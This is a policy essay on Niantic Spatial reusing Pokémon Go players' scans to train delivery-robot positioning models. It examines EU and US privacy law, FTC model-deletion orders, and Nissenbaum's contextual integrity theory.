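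ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a commentary on the Commission's version, concludes that the proposal "clarifies, but it does not transform". That is largely true of the Council's version too. It would settle whether developing AI can be a legitimate interest, but the EDPB and the Cologne court already accept that it can. Niantic Spatial's difficulties are with necessity and reasonable expectations, and the article wouldn't remove either.

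### Would old data be easier to reuse?

Article 88bis concerns only the legal basis for processing and would leave the compatibility test under purpose limitation as it is. Companies therefore couldn't use players' scans from 2021 for delivery robots merely because the new article allowed AI training. Noyb leaves this out when it warns that large technology companies could use everything they have collected over the past decades "with virtually no restrictions".

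The Council also wants to keep the rule that companies generally need consent to read data from someone's phone. The new exceptions that Cornelißen lists include security and measuring audiences, but not AI training. The EDPB argues that companies need fresh consent to reuse data they obtained from a device under this rule, and that argument would be just as strong after the reform.

A wider definition of scientific research could have made more difference, since companies can reuse data for research without passing the compatibility test. The Commission's proposed definition would have allowed research to also serve commercial interests, and a robotics company might have used it to present product development as research. But the first Council draft dropped the new definition, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A recital in that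 draft (Council of the EU, 2026) would confirm that genuine research needs no compatibility test, but training a commercial positioning model still wouldn't count as research.

Niantic Spatial could benefit most from a new article in the Council's position, which covers data whose identifiers a company has replaced with codes. Cornelißen explains that such data wouldn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people, but would become personal again if the recipient passed it to someone who could. This largely follows the SRB judgment. Niantic Spatial could argue that it can't identify the players without Scopely's account records, so it needs no legal basis for training on their scans. That argument might work for a scan of a fountain, but it would be hard to make for a video that shows someone's face or the inside of their home.

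The Council would give AI developers some leeway when sensitive data gets into their training data incidentally. They couldn't collect it deliberately, and they would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from other companies. A mapping company that accidentally received a video of someone's medicine cabinet might therefore not break the law just by receiving it, but once it knew about the video, it would have to remove it from its training data if it could.

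## What have regulators decided about repurposed datasets?

Under EU law, a company that wants to reuse data must consider whether the new use fits the purpose for which it collected the data. The United States has no such general rule, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy models trained on their customers' data. None of those companies was training a robot, and the closest cases involve a photo app, home cameras, a voice assistant and a dating site.

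The FTC mostly relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A company deceives consumers if it misrepresents or omits something material, meaning it affects their choices. It treats them unfairly if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Neither definition mentions the purpose for which a company collected its data.

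All four cases ended in settlements. Everalbum and Ring neither admitted nor denied most of the FTC's allegations, which no court has tested.

### Everalbum's photo app

About 12 million people installed Ever, an app for storing and organising photos. In February 2017 its maker, Everalbum, added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. From July 2018 a help page implied that face recognition was active only for users who had turned it on, but most users couldn't turn it off until April 2019.

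According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos between September 2017 and August 2019 and combined them with public datasets to develop its own face recognition. It made four datasets this way and discarded the technology it had built with the first two. It used the technology built with the fourth in the Ever app and in the products of Paravision, its business brand, which sold face recognition for security, access control and payments. Paravision's customers never received users' photos. Niantic Spatial likewise says its agreement with Vantor doesn't include sharing scans.

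For the fourth dataset, Everalbum used only photos from people who had agreed to face recognition. But in the pop-up, the company had asked them whether they wanted the app to create albums of them and their friends, and hadn't mentioned selling face recognition to other businesses. These users were in much the same position as a Pokémon Go player who agreed to augmented-reality mapping and later learned about the delivery robots.

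The FTC charged Everalbum with deception, for misleading users about their control over face recognition and for breaking a promise to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. It did not charge the company with using the photos for a new purpose.

The remedy went well beyond the charges. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from Ever users, including pictures of their faces. Everalbum had to destroy even the models built from photos of people who had clicked "yes". Before training face recognition on users' data again, it had to tell them all the purposes for which it would use the data, separately from its privacy policy and terms, and get their express consent. The order in effect held Everalbum to a purpose rule that the law did not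 impose on other companies.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the order because the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms that owed much of their value to "ill-gotten data". The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, quoted his remarks.

### Ring's home cameras

Ring sells doorbells and home cameras, and customers often use the cameras in bedrooms and nurseries. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), the FTC said that employees and contractors had watched customers' recordings, in some cases to label people and objects for training algorithms. Until September 2017, every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open any customer's videos, even if their work didn't require it. One employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women.

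Ring's terms said, in the middle of a long legal text, that the company could use recordings to improve and develop products. The FTC objected that customers couldn't have known from this that strangers might watch them in their bedrooms. Ring later had customers tick a box to accept its terms and privacy policy, which the FTC also considered inadequate. In early 2018 Ring limited its research to videos that customers had posted publicly and recordings from staff, friends and relatives who had agreed in writing.

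The FTC accused Ring of deceiving customers about the security of its cameras and of unfairly failing to protect them from hackers. It also accused Ring of unfairly giving thousands of employees and contractors access to intimate recordings without customers' knowledge or consent. This last charge, the closest to the question of training, rests on lack of consent, but it concerns people watching the videos, not an algorithm learning from them. If Ring had trained on the same videos without anyone seeing them, the FTC would have had a harder time showing a substantial injury.

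Ring's case is more relevant to robot vacuums than to Pokémon Go because Ecovacs, like Ring, has people look at pictures from customers' homes. Someone labelling a Pokémon Go player's scan of a fountain sees very little that could hurt the player.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to delete recordings from before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed and labelled for research, along with the models developed from them. The order defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous", which is almost exactly the GDPR's definition, and accepting general terms does not count. The order doesn't cover videos that customers had made public, so it doesn't protect a neighbour filmed by a doorbell if the doorbell's owner posted the clip.

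### Children's voices and Alexa

On the day it announced the Ring case in May 2023, the FTC announced a settlement with Amazon, Ring's parent company, over the voice assistant Alexa. Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and even then it failed to delete all the transcripts. According to the FTC, Amazon used the unlawfully kept data to improve Alexa's algorithm. Children's recordings were particularly valuable for this because children speak differently from adults.

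Amazon said it kept the recordings partly to improve speech recognition, so training was one of its stated purposes. The FTC nevertheless objected under COPPA, the children's privacy law, which forbids companies to keep young children's data longer than is reasonably necessary to provide the service. The FTC also accused Amazon of breaking COPPA's deletion rules and of deceiving users by promising they could delete their data. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that COPPA didn't let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

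Of the four cases, Amazon's comes closest to a decision about purpose. COPPA's retention rule resembles the EU Court of Justice's limit on how long Digi could keep its test database. But the COPPA rule protects only young children, and Amazon's broken promises were a large part of the case.

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child accounts along with certain recordings and location data, and stop creating or improving any product with data that customers had asked it to delete. The FTC's announcement lists no requirement to destroy the Alexa models already trained on the recordings.

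### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai

The most recent case began the earliest, in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, wrote to one of OkCupid's founders that the dating site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data, to train face recognition. Some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

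OkCupid's privacy policy had promised to share personal information only with certain kinds of companies, such as service providers and business partners, unless it first told users and let them opt out. The FTC again based its case on deception, alleging that the recipient was not one of these kinds of companies and that OkCupid had placed no restrictions on what it could do with the photos. It also accused OkCupid and its affiliate Match of hiding the transfer for years.

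The March 2026 settlement permanently bans the companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It includes no fine, because the FTC can't impose one for a first violation of this kind. It also doesn't require the companies to delete models. Unlike many earlier orders, it doesn't require them to set up a compliance programme or notify users, according to the law firm Venable's analysis, *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026).

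Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos, and told the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also deleted all models trained on them. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should not have accepted less. An FTC spokesperson replied that Democrats had manufactured the issue. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

The FTC charged OkCupid with breaking its promise not to share users' photos. If OkCupid's privacy policy had clearly allowed it to give the photos to AI developers, the FTC couldn't have brought the same charge, even though few people upload dating photos to train face recognition. Niantic's May 2025 policy told players that a third party would receive their scans, so a similar case would be hard to bring over scans made after that date.

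### Deception, consent and purpose

| Case | Original purpose | New use | Main legal ground | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Storing and sorting photos | Face recognition for businesses | Deception | Order to delete all of them |
| Ring, 2023 | Home security | Staff labelled videos to train algorithms | Unfair access without consent; also deception and poor security | Order to delete, with an exception |
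| Alexa, 2023 | Answering voice commands | Better speech recognition | Children's privacy law and deception | Ban on using certain data in future products |
| OkCupid, 2026 | Dating | Another company's face recognition | Deception | No order, but Clarifai reported deleting them |

In each of these cases, the FTC could point to something beyond a change of purpose: a false promise, people spying on customers, or a law specific to children. Everalbum alone therefore doesn't show that training on consumer data for a new purpose is illegal in the United States. Niantic Spatial's critics would need to identify a promise that Niantic broke or an injury that players suffered.

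### Changing the policy after collection

Niantic's earlier privacy policies could contain such a promise, because the FTC has long objected to companies that collect data under one policy and use it under another. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. The company had changed its privacy policy, without notifying customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data with third parties. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar charge against 1Health, a genetic testing company that had expanded the kinds of businesses it could share data with and applied the change to people who had already sent in their data.

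The FTC applied this principle to AI in a February 2024 blog post, writing that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024), a company acts unfairly if it makes a material retroactive change without consent, and also deceives customers if it had promised to tell them about such changes and didn't.

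Loeb & Loeb's summary is firmer than the FTC's own wording. The FTC wrote only that such a change "may be" unlawful, and it did so in a blog post, which isn't a regulation. Still, the principle is reasonable, because a privacy promise would do little to protect people if a company could withdraw it once it had their data.

Applying the principle to Pokémon Go is complicated because Niantic Spatial accepts that the old policy covers the old scans. The FTC would have to decide whether training a positioning model for delivery robots broke a promise in that policy. An unfairness charge would be difficult because a scan of a fountain causes little obvious injury. For a deception charge, the FTC would have to show that the stated purpose mattered to players when they decided to scan. It probably mattered to some, but others scanned mainly to earn Poffins, an in-game item.

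The company can also fairly dispute the word "surreptitious", because Niantic publicly announced its plans for the model in 2024. But that announcement came years after the first scans and was no substitute for asking the people who made them.

### Does the present FTC still hold this view?

The 2024 post dates from Lina Khan's time as FTC chair under President Biden. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, has withdrawn much of the guidance her staff published on the agency's blogs, according to Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* cites a Wired report that at least three posts about AI had vanished from the agency's website. Removing blog posts doesn't change the law, though, and Gateway Learning was decided long before Khan became chair.

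The bigger change is in how the FTC thinks about harm. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, gave his personal views in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026). He argued that privacy, unlike price, is often a secondary characteristic of a product, so promises about it may be less likely to affect what consumers do. He also wants the FTC to establish when the harm from a data practice outweighs its benefits.

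This approach would make a case about game scans harder to win, because a player who chose Pokémon Go for the game itself did not choose it for its privacy policy. But that argument is weaker for scanning, because Niantic asked players about scanning separately and told them what the videos were for. Someone who would have refused to help a robotics company might well have relied on that explanation.

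The FTC still enforces privacy promises despite Mufarrige's remarks. When it announced the OkCupid settlement less than three weeks after those remarks, he said that it "enforces the privacy promises that companies make". In January 2026 the FTC also finalised an order against General Motors that Khan's commission had proposed a year earlier. The FTC had alleged that GM used a misleading process to sign drivers up for a feature that rated their driving, then sold their location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set premiums. The order bans GM from giving such data to those agencies for five years. The case concerned insurance rather than AI training, but a carmaker that wanted to train a self-driving system on customers' data would face the same question about what it had told them.

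In August 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reviewed the FTC's proposed statement on AI. Under the proposal, a company whose AI puts other aims ahead of what users expect can avoid deceiving them by disclosing this, but it can't bury the disclosure in its terms of service. The proposal covers how AI systems behave rather than where their training data comes from, but it shows that the present FTC shares one of its predecessor's main objections to what Ring did.

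Children remain the FTC's clearest privacy priority. In a 2025 case, it accused Apitor, a maker of robot toys, of letting a third party in China collect children's personal information without their parents' consent. For adults, Ferguson has asked Congress for a national privacy law. He told senators in April 2026 that Section 5 was "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. In June he predicted a surge of privacy cases in the second half of the year, according to MLex's *Ferguson says FTC poised for jump in US privacy enforcement* (2026).

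### California's expectations test

Under California regulations in force since March 2023, a business may use personal information only for purposes that fit the consumer's reasonable expectations, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which it collected the information. The use must also be necessary and proportionate. The business needs consent for any other use.

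Several factors determine what a consumer can reasonably expect:

- the relationship between the consumer and the business
- the type and amount of information
- where the information came from and how the business collected it
- how specific and prominent the business's disclosures were
- how obvious it was that other companies would be involved

The regulations give the example of a flashlight app, whose users wouldn't expect it to collect their location. The test resembles the EU's compatibility test and would probably give similar results for most of the scan uses discussed earlier.

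California's rule gives somewhat more weight to what a business discloses, if people are likely to notice it. Niantic would have had a strong case if it had mentioned robots on the screen players saw before their first scan. A sentence deep in a privacy policy would have helped much less. The rule also lets the regulator act without proving that a company lied, which is the main thing Section 5 lacks.

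### Street video in Germany and South Korea

European regulators have ruled on cameras on vehicles, though the best-known decision is not about secondary use. In July 2022, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a test car that Austrian police had stopped near Salzburg in 2019. The car's cameras were recording surrounding traffic to test and train a driver-assistance system, but it had no signs telling other road users about the recording. Volkswagen also had no proper data protection contract with the company that carried out the drives, hadn't assessed the risks in advance, and kept incomplete records.

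The authority accepted the test drives themselves because it considered preventing accidents a legitimate purpose. It objected to missing information and paperwork, not to a lack of consent or a change of purpose. The decision is encouraging for companies that openly record streets to develop a machine. It is less encouraging for a company that collected its footage for a game, because Volkswagen had recorded the traffic for driver assistance from the start.

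South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission has allowed selected companies, including developers of self-driving cars and delivery robots, to train on unblurred street video. It did so through the country's regulatory sandbox, a system of temporary, supervised exemptions from ordinary rules. The companies argue that blurring makes the training data worse, because a vehicle may need to detect which way a pedestrian is looking to predict whether they will step into the road.

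As a condition of the permission, the companies must keep the original video in a secure environment, separate from their other systems. They may not use it to identify anyone, use it for other purposes or pass it on to other companies. The people in the video haven't consented to its use, so these conditions have to protect them instead.

This is a sensible approach to the bystander problem, which no consent screen can solve. It also makes companies explain why they need recognisable faces. A developer of collision avoidance has a good reason, but the developer of a positioning model doesn't, because the model doesn't need pedestrians. The Korean exemption also forbids other uses, so a company couldn't rely on it to collect video for a delivery robot and later use that video to train a military system.

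### How many models have regulators deleted?

Orders to delete models are rare. In June 2023 the FTC named five cases in which it had required companies to delete data and to delete or not make products derived from it: Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, Kurbo (a weight-loss app for children), Ring and Alexa. In December 2023 it added an order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops. Not all of these orders required the company to destroy a finished model. The Alexa order, for example, did not.

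European authorities can also order a company to delete a model, but the regulator and the courts let Meta go ahead with its disputed AI training.

The FTC checks compliance mainly through sworn statements. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in writing under penalty of perjury and submit a compliance report after a year. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC promised to publish the compliance report. The FTC could also demand records, interview consenting staff, and pose as a customer. When it announced the settlement in 2021, each violation of a final order carried a penalty of up to $43,280.

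These are serious powers, but neither order requires an independent expert to inspect the company's remaining models. Ring must let outside assessors examine its privacy and security programme, but its proof that it deleted its models is a sworn statement. An inspection would be difficult anyway, because a model's weights don't include a list of the data used to train it. An investigator would need training records that the company itself controls, which is a problem if the company wants to hide something.

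Ring's order also makes an exception when deleting a model is "technically infeasible", in which case the company's chief executive can explain why under oath instead. The order covers only models that Ring has identified, or could reasonably identify, as products of the labelled recordings. This limit is fair to a company that can't reconstruct what its engineers did years ago, but it also favours companies that keep poor records.

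### Models built from deleted models

Deleting one model may achieve little if the company has already used it to build another. Suppose a company trained weights *w*₁ on players' scans, then continued training them on footage from its robots. After *T* steps, the new weights are:

*w*₂ = *w*₁ − *η*( *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_T )

Each *g* is the adjustment computed from one batch of robot footage, and *η* is the step size. The old weights are still part of the formula. If the company deletes the scans and the file containing *w*₁, it still has *w*₂, and the scans have influenced every number in it. Further training may weaken that influence but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

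Everalbum's order probably covers this case, because the company would have developed the second model "in part" with the original data. Ring's order covers it only if Ring can reasonably trace the second model to the original data.

A company can also pass on what a model has learned without copying its weights. It shows new pictures to the old model, records the answers, and trains a new model to give the same ones. In simplified form, it looks for weights *w* that

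minimise Σ ‖ *f*( *x*ᵢ ; *w* ) − *f*( *x*ᵢ ; *w*₁ ) ‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is a new picture and *f* is the model's answer. The formula doesn't include the scans, but they shaped the answers that the second model learns to copy. A company could argue that it never used the scans to develop the second model. The FTC could reply that it used them indirectly, and that "in part" is broad enough to cover this. Neither order settles the question explicitly, but future orders could easily do so by naming models trained on another model's weights or outputs.

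Outside companies make the problem worse. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether Clarifai's models survive in some form through licences or derived models. Clarifai didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It had received the photos almost 12 years earlier, enough time for several generations of face recognition. Ring's order likewise came more than five years after the last recordings it covered. By then a company may have replaced the model for commercial reasons and would lose little by deleting it.

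Deletion orders can still deter companies, particularly if a company faces one soon after training an expensive model. They are threatening partly because they are blunt. Read literally, the order against Everalbum would require a company to destroy a model even if users' photos made up only a tiny share of the training data.

For a company like Niantic Spatial, the cost of a deletion order would depend on which model it covered. The company could delete a small network for one square and train a new one on footage collected for that purpose, without touching the networks for other squares. A large geospatial model trained on billions of images would be far more expensive to replace, and customers who had nothing to do with the scans would lose a working service in the meantime. A regulator could let the company keep the model for a fixed period while it trained a replacement without the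 scans, but the company would keep earning money from the old model until the deadline.

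## Does the reuse break the norms under which people shared the data?

People sometimes object to how a company uses their data even when the company has broken no law or promise. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, gives a way to judge whether such objections are justified.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that each social setting has norms about what information people may gather and how they may pass it on. She builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that different areas of life should distribute goods by different rules, so that money, for example, shouldn't buy a verdict. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness loses no privacy, because patients are supposed to do that. But a doctor who passes the same information to the patient's employer breaks a norm.

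Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, therefore denies that privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it. She thinks people care most that information "flows appropriately". Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such a flow with five parameters:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
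- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the sender passes the information on

Consent is one of many transmission principles, along with others such as confidentiality, sale or a court warrant. Nissenbaum also mentions reciprocity. On a street, you can usually see the people who can see you, and a surveillance camera changes that even if it records nothing a passer-by couldn't have noticed.

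If a new practice changes one of the five parameters so that the flow of information no longer fits the established norm, Nissenbaum presumes that the practice violates privacy. Its defenders can overturn that presumption in a second stage by showing that the new flow is better than the old norm.

### A scan in the game and in the robot

Suppose again that a player scanned a fountain in 2021. The scan went to Niantic, later passed to Niantic Spatial, and helped train a model that a delivery robot now uses to find its position.

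| | Scanning for the game | Passing the scan on for training | Guiding the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The player and any recognisable bystanders | The same | Nobody in the scan, if the model retains no personal data |
| Sender | The player | Niantic | Niantic Spatial |
| Recipient | Niantic, which runs the game | Niantic Spatial, which sells positioning to businesses | Coco |
| Type of information | Video, place, time and phone movements | The same, less whatever Niantic removed | The robot's position and direction |
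| Transmission principle | Voluntary, for game rewards and new AR experiences | A company split, without a new request to the player | A commercial contract |

When the scan moves from the game to training, the subject and most of the information stay the same, but the sender, recipient and transmission principle change. Coco receives nothing about the player, so the delivery deal doesn't transfer the player's personal information. If anyone broke a privacy norm, they did so earlier, when Niantic Spatial obtained the scan or trained a model on it.

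But if Niantic had never split up and had trained the robot model itself, the scan would have stayed with the same company and only its purpose would have changed. Purpose is not one of the five parameters, but it can count as part of the transmission principle, since the player sent the video on the understanding that Niantic wanted it for augmented reality.

The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum, would rather add use as a sixth parameter. Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded" by the idea, because a company that is not allowed to receive certain data can often buy the company that has it. Picea's takeover of iRobot raised a similar worry.

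Using the 2021 scan for delivery robots appears to break the norm under which it was shared, because Niantic had asked for it to create AR experiences. But the reuse changes very little for a bystander who walked past the fountain. Nissenbaum distinguishes a Google Street View car that photographs a house from a passer-by who does the same. By that reasoning, the scan departed from what the bystander could expect as soon as a company received it, years before the deal with Coco.

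Some of the other products are easier to judge. iRobot's testers shared pictures of their homes with the company, and labellers passed some of the pictures to social media groups, which no plausible norm allows. Training robots on Medal's clips would change both who receives the clips and what they are used for.

### Can the benefits justify the new use?

In the second stage, Nissenbaum first compares the interests of everyone affected, then considers ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and finally looks at the aims of the setting. In medicine, for example, confidentiality protects other people as well as the patient. People who expect a doctor to pass on their secrets may lie or stay away, and an infectious disease can then spread. The aims of medicine can also count against a patient's wishes if public health officials need to know about an outbreak.

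The scans can help delivery robots navigate. Popular Science reports that tall buildings interfere with GPS signals and that robots tested on college campuses have got lost or struggled to cross streets. Positioning precise enough to show which side of a kerb a robot is on should make it safer for pedestrians and faster for customers. But better positioning doesn't detect obstacles, so it solves only part of the safety problem. Measuring the benefit would require comparing accidents and delays with and without the VPS.

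Players give up little, because the robot makes no decisions about them and doesn't learn who they are. Couriers, who may lose work to the robots, and pedestrians, who will meet more cameras, have more at stake. According to Popular Science, the robots will send new images back to improve Niantic Spatial's "living map". The benefits of better navigation therefore come with more recording of people who haven't agreed to it.

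The aims of the game give only a weak reason to object to using its data for robots. People play Pokémon Go to have fun, explore and meet others, and using their scans to help robots deliver food serves none of those aims but doesn't seriously harm them either. Players who distrust the company may stop scanning, which would make the AR features worse, but most of the game works without scans.

On balance, using a cleaned-up scan of a fountain for a delivery robot seems justifiable, provided the company tells players and lets them refuse. Nissenbaum's theory is compatible with allowing a flow of data on conditions like these. A company can also limit who receives the data or let outsiders audit its use.

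Military positioning is much harder to justify in the same way. Soldiers and aid workers have a strong interest in finding their way when someone jams GPS, and an army may be defending people against an attack. But the same system could help another army attack them, and people who play together disagree about which wars are just. The setting also matters more here, because a game that invites strangers to explore their town depends on players not having to think about what they are contributing to. Discussing the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data, Nissenbaum says it mattered that the purpose was to manipulate voters and not only to make money. Likewise, a player can reasonably accept an unexpected commercial use of their data but object to a military one.

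### From raw data to a model

Nissenbaum uses the metaphor of a "data food chain" to describe how new information is derived from old. Purchases are low on the chain, and a pregnancy that a department store infers from them is higher. Companies often assume that if they obtained the purchase data properly, they may also use anything they infer from it. Nissenbaum thinks that being able to make an inference doesn't make it right to do so.

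She compares it to fertiliser. A farmer's permission to buy fertiliser and diesel doesn't include permission to combine them into a bomb. The danger of the bomb can also be a reason to restrict the ingredients, and in 2011 the US government proposed registering people who bought large amounts of ammonium nitrate. For personal data, she concludes that neither the looser norm for the original data nor the stricter norm for what is made from it applies automatically, so someone has to evaluate the new flow separately.

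The bottom of the chain consists of what she calls data primitives, such as accelerometer readings and bare GPS coordinates. People have no norms for this data because they don't know what it means. Yet she describes a project that applied machine learning to phone sensor data, including readings of this kind, to predict whether users had an impulsivity disorder. A scan also includes the phone's movements. A few seconds of them would probably reveal little about anyone's personality, but a player who knows only that the phone sends "motion data" can't tell how much they reveal.

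Data can also become revealing when a company combines it from many people. Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney, told Taylor that data from the fitness app Strava had already been used to identify military facilities. Hundreds of runs around the same fence can show where a base is, even if one soldier's run shows very little.

A map that merges many Pokémon Go scans of a fountain reveals less about any one player than the original videos did, so people could reasonably accept wider sharing of the map. But a positioning model can also work out where a photograph was taken, which no single scan can do. Popular Science points out that the police might want to use this ability, although Niantic Spatial hasn't suggested offering it to them. The people at risk would include anyone who posts a picture without wanting to reveal its location, even if they never played the game.

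Nissenbaum wants companies to have to prove that what they derive from data does no harm and meets people's expectations. Under American consumer law, the burden of proof is on the FTC instead. Under her proposal, Niantic Spatial would have to test what the model can reveal about strangers' photographs before selling access to it.

### What people accept in experiments

Researchers have tested the theory with vignette surveys, in which participants rate short descriptions of data flows. Details such as the recipient vary at random, so the researchers can estimate how much each one affects the ratings, even if participants couldn't have explained their ratings themselves.

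Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, asked 569 respondents whether data flows met their expectations, varying who received the data and how it was used. Both details strongly affected the answers, even for information that people generally call sensitive. Respondents whom a standard questionnaire classed as "unconcerned" about privacy still said, on average, that the flows did not meet their expectations. This is evidence that people share some norms despite different general attitudes to privacy.

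A later experiment is more relevant to scans because it concerned location data. Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, analysed ratings from about 1,400 people on a panel designed to represent the US population. Each person rated 30 scenarios on a slider from −100 ("Definitely Not OK") to +100 ("Definitely OK"). One group read who obtained the data, how they obtained it, and which place it revealed. A second group also read how long the tracking lasted, and a third read what the recipient inferred about the person, such as whether they had a drinking problem.

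The table shows how many points the rating changed, compared with a commercial service such as Yelp, when only the recipient was different.

| Recipient | Place only | With duration | With duration and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | +45.6 | +33.2 | +10.1 |
| City emergency service | +42.4 | +16.7 | +4.4 |
| Family member | +33.7 | +23.0 | +19.1 |
| Employer | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.3 |
| Data broker | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

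The recipient affected ratings far more than the technology did. Switching between phones, cameras and fitness trackers changed the rating by about ten points at most. The average rating fell from −29 in the first group to −46 in the third, so people disliked the tracking more when they read what someone could learn from it. Longer tracking also bothered people, but this effect almost disappeared once the scenario included what could be inferred, so they had apparently worried about duration because of what it might reveal.

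These results support the idea that people judge the whole flow of data, but they don't clearly support critics of Niantic Spatial. Respondents rated data brokers no worse than other commercial services, because they disapproved of both. Moving data from one company to another may therefore matter less to people than the theory suggests. Respondents also didn't automatically distrust the state, at least until they read about the inferences. However, the scenarios involved tracking a person, whereas a scan of a fountain mainly records the fountain. None of the scenarios involved armies or robots.

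Attitudes in Europe may not be very different. Vitak, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?*, surveyed 329 Americans and 511 Dutch people in May 2019. Each rated 32 scenarios that varied who received the data, its type and amount, what was inferred from it and the purpose. Average concern was 4.20 out of 5 in the United States and 3.95 in the Netherlands, and both groups rated the uses as highly inappropriate. Many scenarios would worry almost anyone, since the inferences included sexual orientation and mental state. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how people would view the reuse of pictures of a harmless landmark, though they might be a better guide for pictures from a bedroom.

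In Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton's *Measuring Americans’ Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, American Facebook users also cared about purpose and whether people knew about the collection. This is a closer parallel to scans than tracking is, because researchers were reusing something that people had shared for another reason. A direct test would describe the same scan to everyone, but vary whether it went to a game studio, a delivery company or an army, and whether the player knew beforehand. Some scenarios should also replace the fountain with a living room.

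### Are there any norms to break?

Contextual integrity is influential. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, reports that a review of scientists who discuss the theory found no dissenters. But because the theory favours existing norms by default, it can be criticised for protecting the status quo. Nissenbaum admits that it is conservative. She thinks an established norm often reflects a compromise society has already reached, but concedes that critics may find this naive, since powerful people also shape norms. She answers that the second stage can expose bad norms as well as bad innovations.

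For robot training, the presumption only requires companies to justify a new use, which isn't much to ask. The opposite danger seems greater. If companies repurpose enough data for long enough, people will come to expect it, and the companies can then cite an established norm that they created. The second stage is needed here too, because a practice can't pass it merely by being common.

A defender of Niantic could also say that scanning statues for a game was too new in 2020 to have any norms. Niantic's founder had run a mapping firm, the company openly said it was making a map, and mapping firms sell maps. So perhaps its players shouldn't have been surprised to find themselves training robots, though players of an ordinary card game might be.

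This is a fair challenge to the first stage. Nissenbaum now accepts that many new practices have no useful precedent, and that evaluators can then go straight to the interests, values and aims involved. This keeps the theory usable in such cases, but the result depends more on the evaluator's judgement and less on norms that anyone can observe. Niantic, though, had set some expectations itself by telling players what it would do with their videos. It can't easily argue that players had no basis for expecting AR experiences when it had promised them.

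Niantic Spatial usually replies, as it did to Taylor, that players opted in and submitted their scans voluntarily. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, doubts that better notices and consent forms can settle such questions, because they rely on people understanding everything relevant when they agree. A player in 2020 couldn't have considered a deal with Coco that the companies announced six years later. Opting in shows that the player accepted the game's request, but other norms have to determine which uses that acceptance covers.

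The strongest objection to applying contextual integrity here is that it concerns personal information, and a well-cleaned scan of a statue may contain none. Some players would still feel used even if Niantic Spatial proved that its model contained nothing about them. Their complaint must then be about something other than privacy, most plausibly that their work was unpaid or what it was used for.

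### Unpaid work

Scanning has some features of a job. Niantic chose the places, asked for a particular kind of recording, rejected poor recordings and rewarded good ones. Other companies now pay people for similar recordings. Tom Sulston of the campaign group Digital Rights Watch told Taylor that with free software, users are often "the product to be sold". He called for regulators to test whether such uses of data are fair and reasonable.

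People often help companies without being workers, for example by reporting a broken link or reviewing a restaurant, and few expect a share of the profits. Pokémon Go players could ignore the task, and those who did it got game items in return. Even at the wages that data companies pay, few of them would have earned a meaningful sum.

Each player also contributed only a tiny share of the data. If the company has roughly 150 million scans, a keen player who made 1,000 of them supplied one in every 150,000. Removing that player's scans would probably make no noticeable difference to the model. One could therefore conclude that a small, voluntary contribution gives the player no claim on what the company later builds.

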